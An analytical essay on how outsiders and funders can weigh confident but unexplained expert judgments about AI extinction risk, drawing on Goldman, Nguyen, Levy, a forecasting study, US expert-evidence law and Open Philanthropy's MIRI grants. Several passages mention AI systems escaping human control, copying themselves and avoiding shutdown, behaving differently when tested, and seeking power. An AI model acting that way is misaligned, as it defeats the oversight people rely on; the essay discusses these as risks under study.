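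In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what AI would achieve before it became deadly. Ngo expected it to become superhuman at proving theorems by then and supposed that Yudkowsky did not. Yudkowsky answered that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, before the world ends. Ngo's view also allowed for such a proof, so a proof can't help us choose between their views.

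### The argument at book length

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their fullest attempt to write out the argument for the public. They explain at length that companies grow AI through training and do not design what it wants. They tell a story in which one such AI kills everyone, and compare alignment with building space probes and nuclear reactors, where engineers may not get a chance to fix a fatal mistake. They also put long answers to common objections on a companion website.

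They give a better answer there than Yudkowsky gave Ngo to the complaint that the theory makes few near-term predictions. They say one can know the outcome without knowing the steps, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a timetable. But we are sure about the ice because people have seen ice melt many times, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

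Some reviewers who knew the subject well accepted much of the danger but found the case for near-certainty incomplete. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book relied too heavily on the comparison with evolution, because developers can observe a model in many situations and adjust its training in ways evolution could not. He also thought it moved too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophe, since an AI that wants slightly the wrong things might still prefer a deal with humans to a war. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the book's case depended on AI improving very suddenly, an assumption it hardly defended. If progress is gradual, researchers can practise on systems almost as capable as the dangerous ones.

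The book's reply to this last objection is that, however gradual progress is, there will be a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, and researchers can only practise before. Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, made a similar reply to Collier. It's true that gradual progress doesn't remove the critical try, but it should make that try easier, because the last safe system would closely resemble the first dangerous one. The disagreement is again about how well solutions carry over, as it was when Yudkowsky and Christiano left it in 2022. As of December 2026, nobody has built a system that could settle it.

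The book makes deference easier to measure. After finishing it, a reader can estimate what probability the arguments alone justify. If that estimate is 40%, raising it to 99% means deferring to the authors.

### A researcher who is sure that the risk is small

Yann LeCun is about as confident in the other direction. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity below 0.01%, and in 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of this threat was "complete B.S."

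LeCun gives reasons too. He says that language models understand too little about the physical world to come near human intelligence, that machines won't want to dominate people unless someone builds them that way, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. These are sensible grounds for doubting Yudkowsky, but they don't justify an estimate as low as one in 10,000. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a machine might seek it without any built-in wish to dominate. The comparison with jet engines holds only if engineers survive their early failures, and Yudkowsky denies that they will.

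LeCun has built AI systems for decades and Yudkowsky has not, so LeCun has had far better feedback on how to make them work. But he has had no more feedback than anyone else on how a superintelligence would behave. Hinton and Bengio have experience comparable to LeCun's, and both consider the danger serious.

His record is mixed as well. He kept working on neural networks when most of his field had given up on them, and he was right. But in January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

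He has also argued that language models can't be reliable over long answers, because they produce text one small piece at a time and any piece can lead them astray. If each piece has a chance *e* of causing a fatal error, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 1% and *n* at 1,000, the formula gives about 0.004%. It assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one. But models often notice and fix their own mistakes, and in METR's figures from spring 2026, the best model completed three-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

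These two misses are as selective a sample as Garfinkel's examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often LeCun is wrong. But they weaken the first of his reasons, because both times he underestimated what language models could learn to do.

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. To reach Yudkowsky's near-certainty, say 99%, she would have to multiply the odds by about 900. Deference alone would justify this only if Yudkowsky were at least 900 times as likely to say 99% in a doomed world as in a safe one. To reach LeCun's 0.01%, she would have to divide the odds by about 1,100, so he would have to be at least 1,100 times as likely to give that figure in a safe world as in a doomed one. Neither man has a record that comes close to showing such reliability.

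## How outsiders can choose between experts who disagree

Most people who have to act on the dispute about AI risk can't judge the arguments. Suppose a science ministry official who trained as a chemist has to brief her minister on whether AI could escape human control. One AI researcher has told her that catastrophe is nearly certain, and another that the idea is absurd. Both know far more about AI than she does, but neither gave reasons that justify such confidence. A journalist reporting the dispute is in much the same position.

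Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares outsiders with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help outsiders judge experts in a similar way: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

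### What is left when an expert gives no adequate reasons

An outsider can watch how experts debate, though she usually can't check their technical premises or judge how well those premises support their conclusions. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to, the first probably knows more, even if the outsider can't check any of the answers. Goldman thinks speed and fluency are much weaker signs, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can have both without the knowledge. Most of this evidence is unavailable when an expert gives no adequate reasons, though the outsider can still see whether that expert finds faults in a rival's case that the rival can't repair.

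Not having the experts' arguments is less serious than it sounds because, as Goldman points out, an outsider can have good grounds for thinking that an expert has good reasons without knowing what those reasons are.

Agreement from other experts could supply such grounds, unless they mostly repeat one another, as the researcher's former students did. If *H* is the claim and *X* and *Y* are the experts, *Y*'s agreement adds something only if

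P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false)

If an expert is equally likely to agree with a colleague whether she is right or wrong, his agreement is no further evidence that she is right. This holds even if he agrees with her on only 40% of questions.

A supporter's agreement with an expert can count if he ran his own experiment, or if he listened to her reasons and looked hard for flaws she missed. But if she can't give adequate reasons, his agreement counts only if he reached the same view on his own. The official should therefore ask an expert's supporters what convinced them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have usually learned from the same few others. That seems right for AI risk,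 since many of the worried researchers first met the arguments in the same books and on the same websites.

Third parties can vouch for an expert's judgment through degrees, prizes, job offers and conversation, even if she never explains it. The official has to ask exactly what they are vouching for. Yann LeCun's Turing Award is excellent evidence that he understands neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio shared the award and disagree with him about the dangers of AI. Goldman also cites a book in which Robyn Dawes argued that mental health professionals' expertise is doubtful despite their impressive credentials.

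Outsiders can look at experts' interests even when the experts can't explain their judgment, and this evidence matters more when nobody can check the reasoning for bias. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to fund work on the better drugs. In the AI dispute, interests rarely give an outsider reason to favour one side, because some people who call the risk manageable work for companies that sell AI, and some who call it severe work for organizations that raise money to reduce it. The official might give the most weight to people who speak against their own interests, such as a company's engineer who says its product is dangerous.

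Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence for choosing between them. Outsiders can check these records because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for anyone to answer later. Goldman's example is a prediction that Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. Hardly anyone can check this now, but on that day people there will be able to check it by looking up. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, whether or not she can explain it.

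The official can't check the claim she cares about the way she could check a predicted eclipse. Nobody would be left to confirm that AI had killed everyone, and if it hasn't killed anyone by 2040, the worried researcher can say that the danger still lies ahead. The official can only compare the two experts on nearer-term questions, and the forecasting tournaments gave little reason to think that accuracy on those shows who is right about the distant one.

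*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* takes the more pessimistic view that outsiders who are in doubt can't reliably reach a better justified judgment by assessing rival experts. This is plausible when the experts have similar records and interests, but much less so when one has been right on 18 of 20 public predictions and the other on 11.

### Nguyen's cognitive islands

Track records help only if outsiders can eventually see who was right. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (Nguyen, 2020) discusses fields where they can't, and where only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test of expertise that outsiders could use and no link to another field that has one. Morality and art are plausible examples. Someone who wants a guide to good painting can't check critics against known answers, so she has to use her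 own taste to choose one.

If a beginner's taste is bad, she will probably choose a bad critic, who will make it worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. In a simple invented model of it, a beginner answers yes-or-no questions and follows whichever of two advisers agrees with her more often. One adviser is right 80% of the time, and the other, who is systematically mistaken, only 20%. In each round, the beginner's own accuracy moves halfway towards that of the adviser she follows.

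| The beginner's accuracy | How often the good adviser agrees with her | How often the bad adviser agrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| 40% at the start | 44% | 56% |
| 30% after one round | 38% | 62% |
| 25% after two rounds | 35% | 65% |

As a beginner who follows a bad adviser gets worse, the adviser seems more trustworthy to her. A beginner who starts out right 60% of the time and follows a good adviser sees the same percentages, so neither beginner can tell from them whether her adviser is good.

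Some philosophers conclude that people who need expert advice on an island will never find it. A journalist who extended this conclusion to experts everywhere would arrive at what the Reuters Institute (2026) calls epistemic nihilism, the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted. Nguyen thinks we have some ways of finding experts on islands, but that these methods leave us exposed to the trap.

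Outsiders can score alignment researchers' predictions about existing systems, but not their opinions about which research projects are worth doing or how a machine far more intelligent than people would behave. For example, when a model trained on insecure code began to recommend enslaving humanity, people didn't need expertise to see that something had gone wrong. The questions outsiders can't score are related to fields with good tests, such as machine learning and computer security. But alignment researchers disagree about how much we can learn from today's systems, so an outsider would need expertise to judge whether findings from those fields apply.

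The official could therefore fall into Nguyen's trap whether she starts with the worried camp or the sceptics. If she finds one camp's essays profound, she may take its members as guides, learn from them what a good argument looks like, and then find the essays even more profound. She would be safer choosing her guides by their answers to questions about existing systems, before she has absorbed anyone's idea of a good argument.

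### Levy's defence of deference

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks people like the official should mostly accept what recognised experts tell them. He argues in *Bad Beliefs* that this is rational, because an apparent expert's word is strong evidence for someone who can't assess the subject herself. One of his examples is the nineteenth-century explorers who ignored indigenous people's advice about food, though it could have saved their lives.

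Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, object that these explorers deferred all the time, for instance to navigators, and died because they deferred only to people like themselves, as many people with absurd beliefs do today. They also describe a student who hears from a biology professor that the evidence proves evolution, and from a philosophy professor that biologists believe in it through something close to indoctrination. Levy wants novices to rely on markers of expertise, such as a university post, because they can't judge expertise directly. Both professors have these markers, so Levy's advice can't help the student choose between them.

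Simpson and Handfield also describe a follower of a doomsday cult whose leader is clever, charismatic and believed by respectable people. When the leader's date for the end of the world passes, he announces that it will actually happen in twelve months, perhaps citing astronomy that the follower can't check. Someone outside the cult tells the follower that he has been deceived. Simpson and Handfield think the follower should stop trusting the leader, even though he can't find the error in the astronomy and the leader still has all his markers of expertise.

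In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (Levy, 2025), Levy replies that he never recommended uncritical deference. He thinks people automatically consider whether a speaker is competent, has a motive to mislead them and is saying something plausible. But he rejects the rule that we should discount experts whenever we think we have caught them making excuses. Climate sceptics, for example, wrongly say that scientists switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because cold winters had undermined the theory. Levy says that outsiders who believe they have found an expert's mistake should usually suspect that the mistake is their own, and should never decide the matter without help from other people who know the subject.

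The climate example shows that outsiders are bad at recognising excuses. The cult's follower has more evidence, because he saw a dated prediction fail, which anyone can recognise. The official can therefore count failed predictions herself and ask a third expert whether an explanation for one of them is reasonable. The dates Yudkowsky gave for nanotechnology and superhuman AI in his early work have also passed, but he disowned that work, which the cult leader would never do.

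An outsider can't use Levy's position to decide which side is right about AI, since people with excellent credentials are on both. But it is a reason not to dismiss either side just because its claim sounds absurd. Levy agrees with his critics that a community learns more when some of its members dissent, but he wants them to dissent within the narrow area they know well.

### When the two sides argued for two months

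A minister might ask the experts to talk until they agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

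Participants debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarize each other's views. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, most of which would have answers by 2030.

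| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4 was released.

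Rosenberg and colleagues found that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of it either. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether an independent testing group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

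Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed more about the pace of events after that. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The worried group put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI, such as the loss of half the population, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

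More fundamentally, the participants disagreed about how to predict unprecedented events. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought humanity would die out only if many separate things went wrong. The worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

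The two groups also trusted different people. One crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Ngo, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. One worried participant would have gone from 30% to 15% if they did, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed their estimates. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, which mattered much less to the other group. One would expect this on a cognitive island, where people can test an expert only against other experts they already trust.

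The study included only 22 people, whom the researchers had chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how often such debates fail. In other fields, researchers who work with their opponents seem to do somewhat better. In the survey in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But some of those researchers had run new studies together, while the participants in the AI project mostly had only each other's arguments.

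The official can conclude that another debate probably won't settle the matter for her, but she may not need it settled. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That can't be right for every policy, since some precautions would be justified at 25% but not at 1%. But testing powerful systems before release is cheap enough to be worthwhile at either probability.

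### The tire expert and the perfume tester

American judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. According to Goldman, from 1923 to 1993 they mainly asked whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made this one of several considerations, along with whether anyone had tested the method, how often it went wrong and whether other scientists had reviewed it.

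These questions suit a laboratory method better than a skill learned over a career. The Court dealt with such a skill in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). A tire on the Carmichael family's minivan had blown out, and one passenger had died. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, had worked with tires for many years and was ready to testify that a defect had caused the blowout. He looked for four signs that a tire had been underinflated or overloaded, and believed that if he found fewer than two, the tire was probably defective. This tire showed traces of all four, but he judged them too slight to count. The tread had worn away completely in places, yet he couldn't say whether the tire had travelled more than 10,000 miles, or more than 50,000.

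The Court held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience, and that the trial judge was entitled to exclude Carlson's. The justices accepted that an expert can learn a lot by looking at and feeling a tire, but they doubted that Carlson could use his method to reach his conclusion about this particular tire.

In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael, the US Supreme Court said it can be useful to ask whether others in the field would accept an expert's preparation, even when the expert is a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. He doesn't have to explain how he tells them apart. A judge who doubted him could also ask for a black-box test in which he identifies odours from numbered bottles.

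Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now covers all such witnesses. The side that calls an expert must show that her testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. That was already the law, but an amendment in 2023 stated it in the rule itself. An official note from 2000 adds that a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to her conclusion, and that judges must do more than "taking the expert's word for it." Taken together, *Kumho*, the rule and the note require roughly the following of her:

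1. She has relevant experience or training.
2. She knows enough facts about the case.
3. She can explain how her experience leads to her conclusion.
4. She can explain why that experience is enough to support it.
5. She has applied it reliably to this case, with the care she would take in her ordinary work.

An expert with tacit knowledge can still meet the third requirement. The note gives the example of a police officer who interprets drug dealers' code words. He can say that dealers regularly use such words and that he has listened to a great many of their conversations, without giving a rule for decoding each one. A neonatal nurse could likewise say that she has cared for hundreds of premature babies, that she has often noticed an infection before tests detected it, and that this baby looks the way those infected babies did. A court can assess these reasons for trusting her judgment even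 if she can't list the cues behind it.

### A researcher who says an AI system is unsafe

Suppose a researcher at a government testing institute has examined 30 AI models before their release. She spends two weeks with a new model, which has passed all the standard tests, and then tells the official that it is unsafe. When the official asks what she means, she makes two claims. An invented record shows how differently they fare:

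| What she must show | "Criminals will use it to break into computers" | "It will try to escape human control" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | Criminals later used eight of her 30 models this way | None of her 30 models tried this after release |
| Enough facts | Two weeks of testing | The same two weeks, but the model may behave differently when it notices a test |
| How the experience leads to the conclusion | The model gives in to the same kinds of request as those eight | Its evasive answers remind her of some small experiments |
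| Why the experience is enough | She had warned about six of the eight, and about two of the other 22 | She has no record, because the outcome hasn't occurred |
| Reliable application | Another tester reached the same verdict without knowing hers | Another tester agrees, but learned the theory from her |

Her record on the first claim gives her warnings a likelihood ratio of (6/8)/(2/22), or about 8. If one in ten models that pass the standard tests later helps criminals in this way, her warning raises the chance to nearly 50%. Thirty models is a small sample, and her judgment may be less reliable for models that pass the tests. Still, the official has good reason to delay the release and investigate further. A judge would probably let a jury hear this claim and exclude the other.

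The official shouldn't copy the judge completely, though. When the judge excluded Carlson's testimony, the Carmichaels lost their case because they had to prove that the tire was defective. But the official still has no evidence that the model is safe if she sets aside the researcher's second claim. She can ask what test result would make the researcher less worried, and have someone run that test.

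She should also apply the five requirements to the company's engineer, who says from long experience that the model is harmless. He may know this model much better than the researcher does, and he may have a good record of predicting how customers misuse the company's products. But he has never worked with a system that could escape human control either, so his track record supports his assurance that this one won't try no better than the researcher's supports her warning.

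## How funders should treat a researcher's unexplained confidence

A foundation can sensibly fund a project that it expects to fail. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure her idea will work but can't say why, and she asks a foundation for $1 million. The foundation's staff put the chance at 10%. If success would be worth $20 million, the expected value is $2 million, so the expected gain is $1 million after subtracting the grant. She only has to convince the staff that the chance of success is above 5%, the point at which the grant breaks even.

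Katharine McCormick made this kind of bet in the 1950s, when she paid for most of the early research behind the contraceptive pill. But we remember her because the pill worked, and few people could name a donor whose unlikely project failed.

A foundation that makes ten such grants has a 35% chance of seeing all ten fail, even if its estimates are perfect. With 30 grants, the chance that all fail is 4%. Funders therefore get slow, noisy feedback on their own judgment, which is one reason to be careful about whose judgment they rely on. They should also make their own estimate of what success would be worth, because otherwise a researcher could justify any grant by promising a bigger payoff.

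### Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI

Open Philanthropy faced this choice in 2016 with MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI was working on a theory, called Agent Foundations, of how a reliable machine should reason. One problem was how such a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Few people outside MIRI thought this was the way to make AI safe, though most weren't qualified to judge.

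Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight academics reviewed them, and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

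Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year, which would have met most of MIRI's needs. It thought one could argue for any amount between those two figures, or for nothing, and chose the one that best expressed its attitude. Its staff remained unconvinced by the research, but they gave weight to MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem, the value of having unusual approaches in the field, and the chance that their own assessment was wrong. Part of the money was also meant to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

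In making this grant, the funder's staff deferred very little to MIRI's confidence in its research and relied mostly on their own view of MIRI's past influence. They also noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic. He may have seen something the others missed, or people who find a subject promising may be more likely to stay with it for years.

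MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. Suppose busy reviewers would be unimpressed by 80% of research programs that are making progress and 90% of those that aren't. Their poor reviews then multiply the odds of progress by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which barely changes them. MIRI could well have been right. But a researcher who had made no progress could make the same prediction and see it come true, so the correct prediction isn't evidence in MIRI's favour either.

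### One outside reviewer and $3.75 million

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field, and Open Philanthropy had found nobody comparable who was as enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, and concluded only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

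That is a reasonable way to use one expert's enthusiasm when a small chance is enough. But one favourable answer means less when a funder has asked many people. If each of 13 reviewers has a 10% chance of loving a program that will fail, and they judge independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will love it. Open Philanthropy had already heard from 12 advisers and academics. The new reviewer's reputation was a good reason to give this opinion more weight than the others, but other donors couldn't check that reputation because Open Philanthropy didn't publish the name.

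The review also covered only part of the funded work. In 2017 MIRI began a new program, most of it secret, to find a basis for safe AI that did not depend on ordinary machine learning. Someone who admired the published work on logical induction had not evaluated the secret work, so the funder relied on MIRI's own judgment of it.

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the grant also depended on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere. This condition protects a charity from relying on one funder. It also provides a second opinion, but only if the other donors make up their own minds, and a large grant from a careful funder is likely to persuade them to give.

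### The committee's grants, and what became of the research

In 2019 Open Philanthropy had a committee of staff and outside advisers decide how much to grant. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how each member divided a fixed budget among several organizations, or saved some of it, and how the members' allocations were then averaged. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over a majority vote to leave room for individual judgment. If four members would give an organization nothing and the fifth would give it $5 million, the organization gets nothing under a majority vote but $1 million under averaging.

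| Year | Grant to MIRI | Whose judgment mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy's staff, who overrode mostly unimpressed reviewers |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One outside researcher |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | The committee's average |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | The committee's average |

In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The 2017 review arguably provided one. But in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and it repeated this for the 2020 grant. It mentioned no new result in either explanation. The 2020 award was MIRI's largest so far, and MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60% of its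 budget for the next two years.

Eight months later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the program begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

Agent Foundations, which Open Philanthropy had reviewed, lasted longer. In 2023 MIRI decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. It closed the Agent Foundations team in 2024. Abram Demski, a former member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Commenting on the newsletter that announced the change, a MIRI staff member (2024) explained that the leadership didn't have enough hope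 in the work to keep supporting it, though the staff member was still glad it existed.

The research's failure is only weak evidence that the grants were mistakes. A project with a 10% chance of success fails 90% of the time, and one with a 1% chance fails 99% of the time, so failure favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. The advisers' conditional forecast is more informative. Deep learning did produce the powerful systems of 2026, and MIRI's own leaders came to doubt that Agent Foundations could help in time. The unimpressed advisers now look closer to the truth about the research's relevance than the enthusiasts do. A funder can still defend the first grant, because it was small and its justification didn't depend on the research working. The 2020 grant is harder to defend from the published reasons, because it was 15 times as large and rested on much the same case.

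MIRI still attracts money. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These donors are backing a different judgment, since MIRI (2025) describes its main job as warning the public and helping governments stop the race to superintelligence. Its record in mathematics is little evidence of how well it will do this. Donors can check some of the results, such as whether its book sold or legislators took up its draft agreement, but they can't check the claim about extinction that makes the work seem so valuable.

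### How well grant reviewers predict results

Perhaps Open Philanthropy should have trusted its reviewers more. The best evidence on reviewers comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which scores tens of thousands of medical research proposals a year. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the scores of more than 130,000 funded grants with their results. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse produced 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations, even among scientists with similar careers.

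Reviewers have some skill at predicting which grants will be productive. But Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed roughly 100,000 NIH grants that had scored in the top fifth and found that the scores hardly separated productive grants from unproductive ones. Most funders have to choose among proposals in this range, since the hopeless ones are easy to reject. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers score 25 NIH proposals in panels like the real ones. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same proposal were no closer than scores for different proposals. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers might have agreed more on a mix of good and bad proposals.

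These studies are limited because nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have produced. They also measure success by publications and citations, which may miss the rare discovery that justifies a risky grant.

Funders can also score their own staff's predictions. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, asked its staff to put probabilities on predictions about their grants, and by 2022 it had scored 743 of them. The Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The staff were well calibrated, except that they were overconfident when at least 90% sure. They were much worse at distinguishing predictions that would come true from those that wouldn't. They usually scored their own predictions, which may have made the results look better. GiveWell, which funds global health programs, checked 198 of its grant forecasts in a similar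 way and also found the overall score reasonable.

A foundation should therefore correct a program officer's "I'm 95% sure about this grant" just as it would correct the researcher's.

### Letting one reviewer decide, or drawing lots

If reviewers disagree so much, averaging their scores will favour proposals that nobody minds. Some funders instead let one enthusiastic reviewer decide. In one of its programs, the Villum Foundation in Denmark hides applicants' names and lets a reviewer choose a proposal for funding even if the other reviewers dislike it, which is often called a golden ticket. Andrey Malenko and colleagues found that many prominent American venture capital firms will invest in a young company if one partner strongly supports it. The same firms usually require a majority or all of the partners to agree before they invest in older companies.

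An invented example shows why they might switch. Suppose 1,000 proposals include 10 that would succeed. Each of five reviewers, judging independently, loves 20% of the successes and 2% of the rest. A grant costs $1 million and a success is worth $20 million.

| Rule | Successes funded | Failures funded | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer must love it | 6.7 | 95 | $33 million |
| Three of the five must love it | 0.6 | 0.1 | $11 million |

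The first rule funds 14 failures for every success, but it earns three times as much as the second. If a success were worth only $15 million, the first rule would lose a little money and the second would still gain. So funding a proposal because one reviewer loves it makes sense when the prizes are very large, the grants are small, and reviewers love successes more often than failures, even if they can't explain why. If they love 2% of successes and 2% of failures, the first rule spends a lot of money at random.

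A funder that wants to choose projects at random can do so more cheaply with a lottery. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is workable and could transform its field, and then the council draws lots among those that qualify. In a survey that Mengyao Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63% of the applicants who answered approved of using a lottery for Explorer Grants, and 40% approved of using one for other kinds of grant.

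Lotteries discard whatever the reviewers know beyond the basic check, which may be little if the NIH results apply. But a funder that records the reviewers' scores before drawing lots can later find out whether the high-scoring winners did better than the low-scoring ones, feedback that ordinary grant committees never get. A foundation could use both methods by letting each reviewer champion one proposal and drawing lots among the remaining good ones.

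### What early investors learn from a gut feeling

Investors who put their own money into very new companies are in a similar position to a foundation considering a researcher who cannot explain their confidence. In *Managing the Unknowable*, Laura Huang and Jone Pearce (2015) studied these investors through interviews, an experiment and a follow-up of real investments. The investors expected to lose everything on most companies and were looking for the rare one that would pay back many times over. They studied the business figures, but usually followed their gut feeling about the entrepreneur when the two conflicted. Their assessments of the entrepreneurs predicted which companies were extraordinarily profitable four years later.

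This is some of the best evidence that an unexplained judgment can pick out rare successes. But investors who like a founder may give the founder more help and introductions to other investors, which could make the prediction come true. The investors were also judging a person they had met. A foundation's staff might likewise learn to recognize a scientist who will persist and notice errors, but that wouldn't tell them whether the scientist's theory is correct.

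Other investors have done less well. William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2014) described a successful venture capital firm whose partners scored each company when they first invested. Among the companies they funded, the correlation between those scores and eventual performance was only about 0.1. As with the NIH grants, the partners had already turned down the companies they liked least. They coped with their poor foresight by investing a little at a time.

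### How alignment funders decide in 2026

Alignment research now has several large funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others among the supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. It calls their support a strong vote of confidence. But the field is small, so the five may have consulted the same people.

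In 2022, Coefficient Giving closed the committee that set MIRI's grants and gave the work to specialist teams, so a grant now depends more on the staff who know that area.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, appoints several recommenders. Each states how valuable the first dollars to a project would be and how quickly that value falls as the project gets more. The funders decide how much to rely on each recommender, and a computer program uses these judgments to suggest grants. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

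It also attaches conditions. In 2025 it offered to match other donors' gifts to MIRI, up to $1.6 million. About 350 people gave to that campaign, 195 of them for the first time. If many gave because of the match, their gifts are weak evidence that they had judged MIRI's work for themselves.

### Shares of the budget instead of averaged probabilities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method resembles a proposal by Richard Ngo. His *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022) considers what to do when experts disagree about so much that nobody can combine their views sensibly. Ngo uses "worldview" to mean a connected set of beliefs about what matters and what works. He would give each worldview a share of the resources, plan how to spend each share according to that worldview, and look for compromises between the plans. This differs from the usual approach, which is to average the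 experts' probabilities and then choose.

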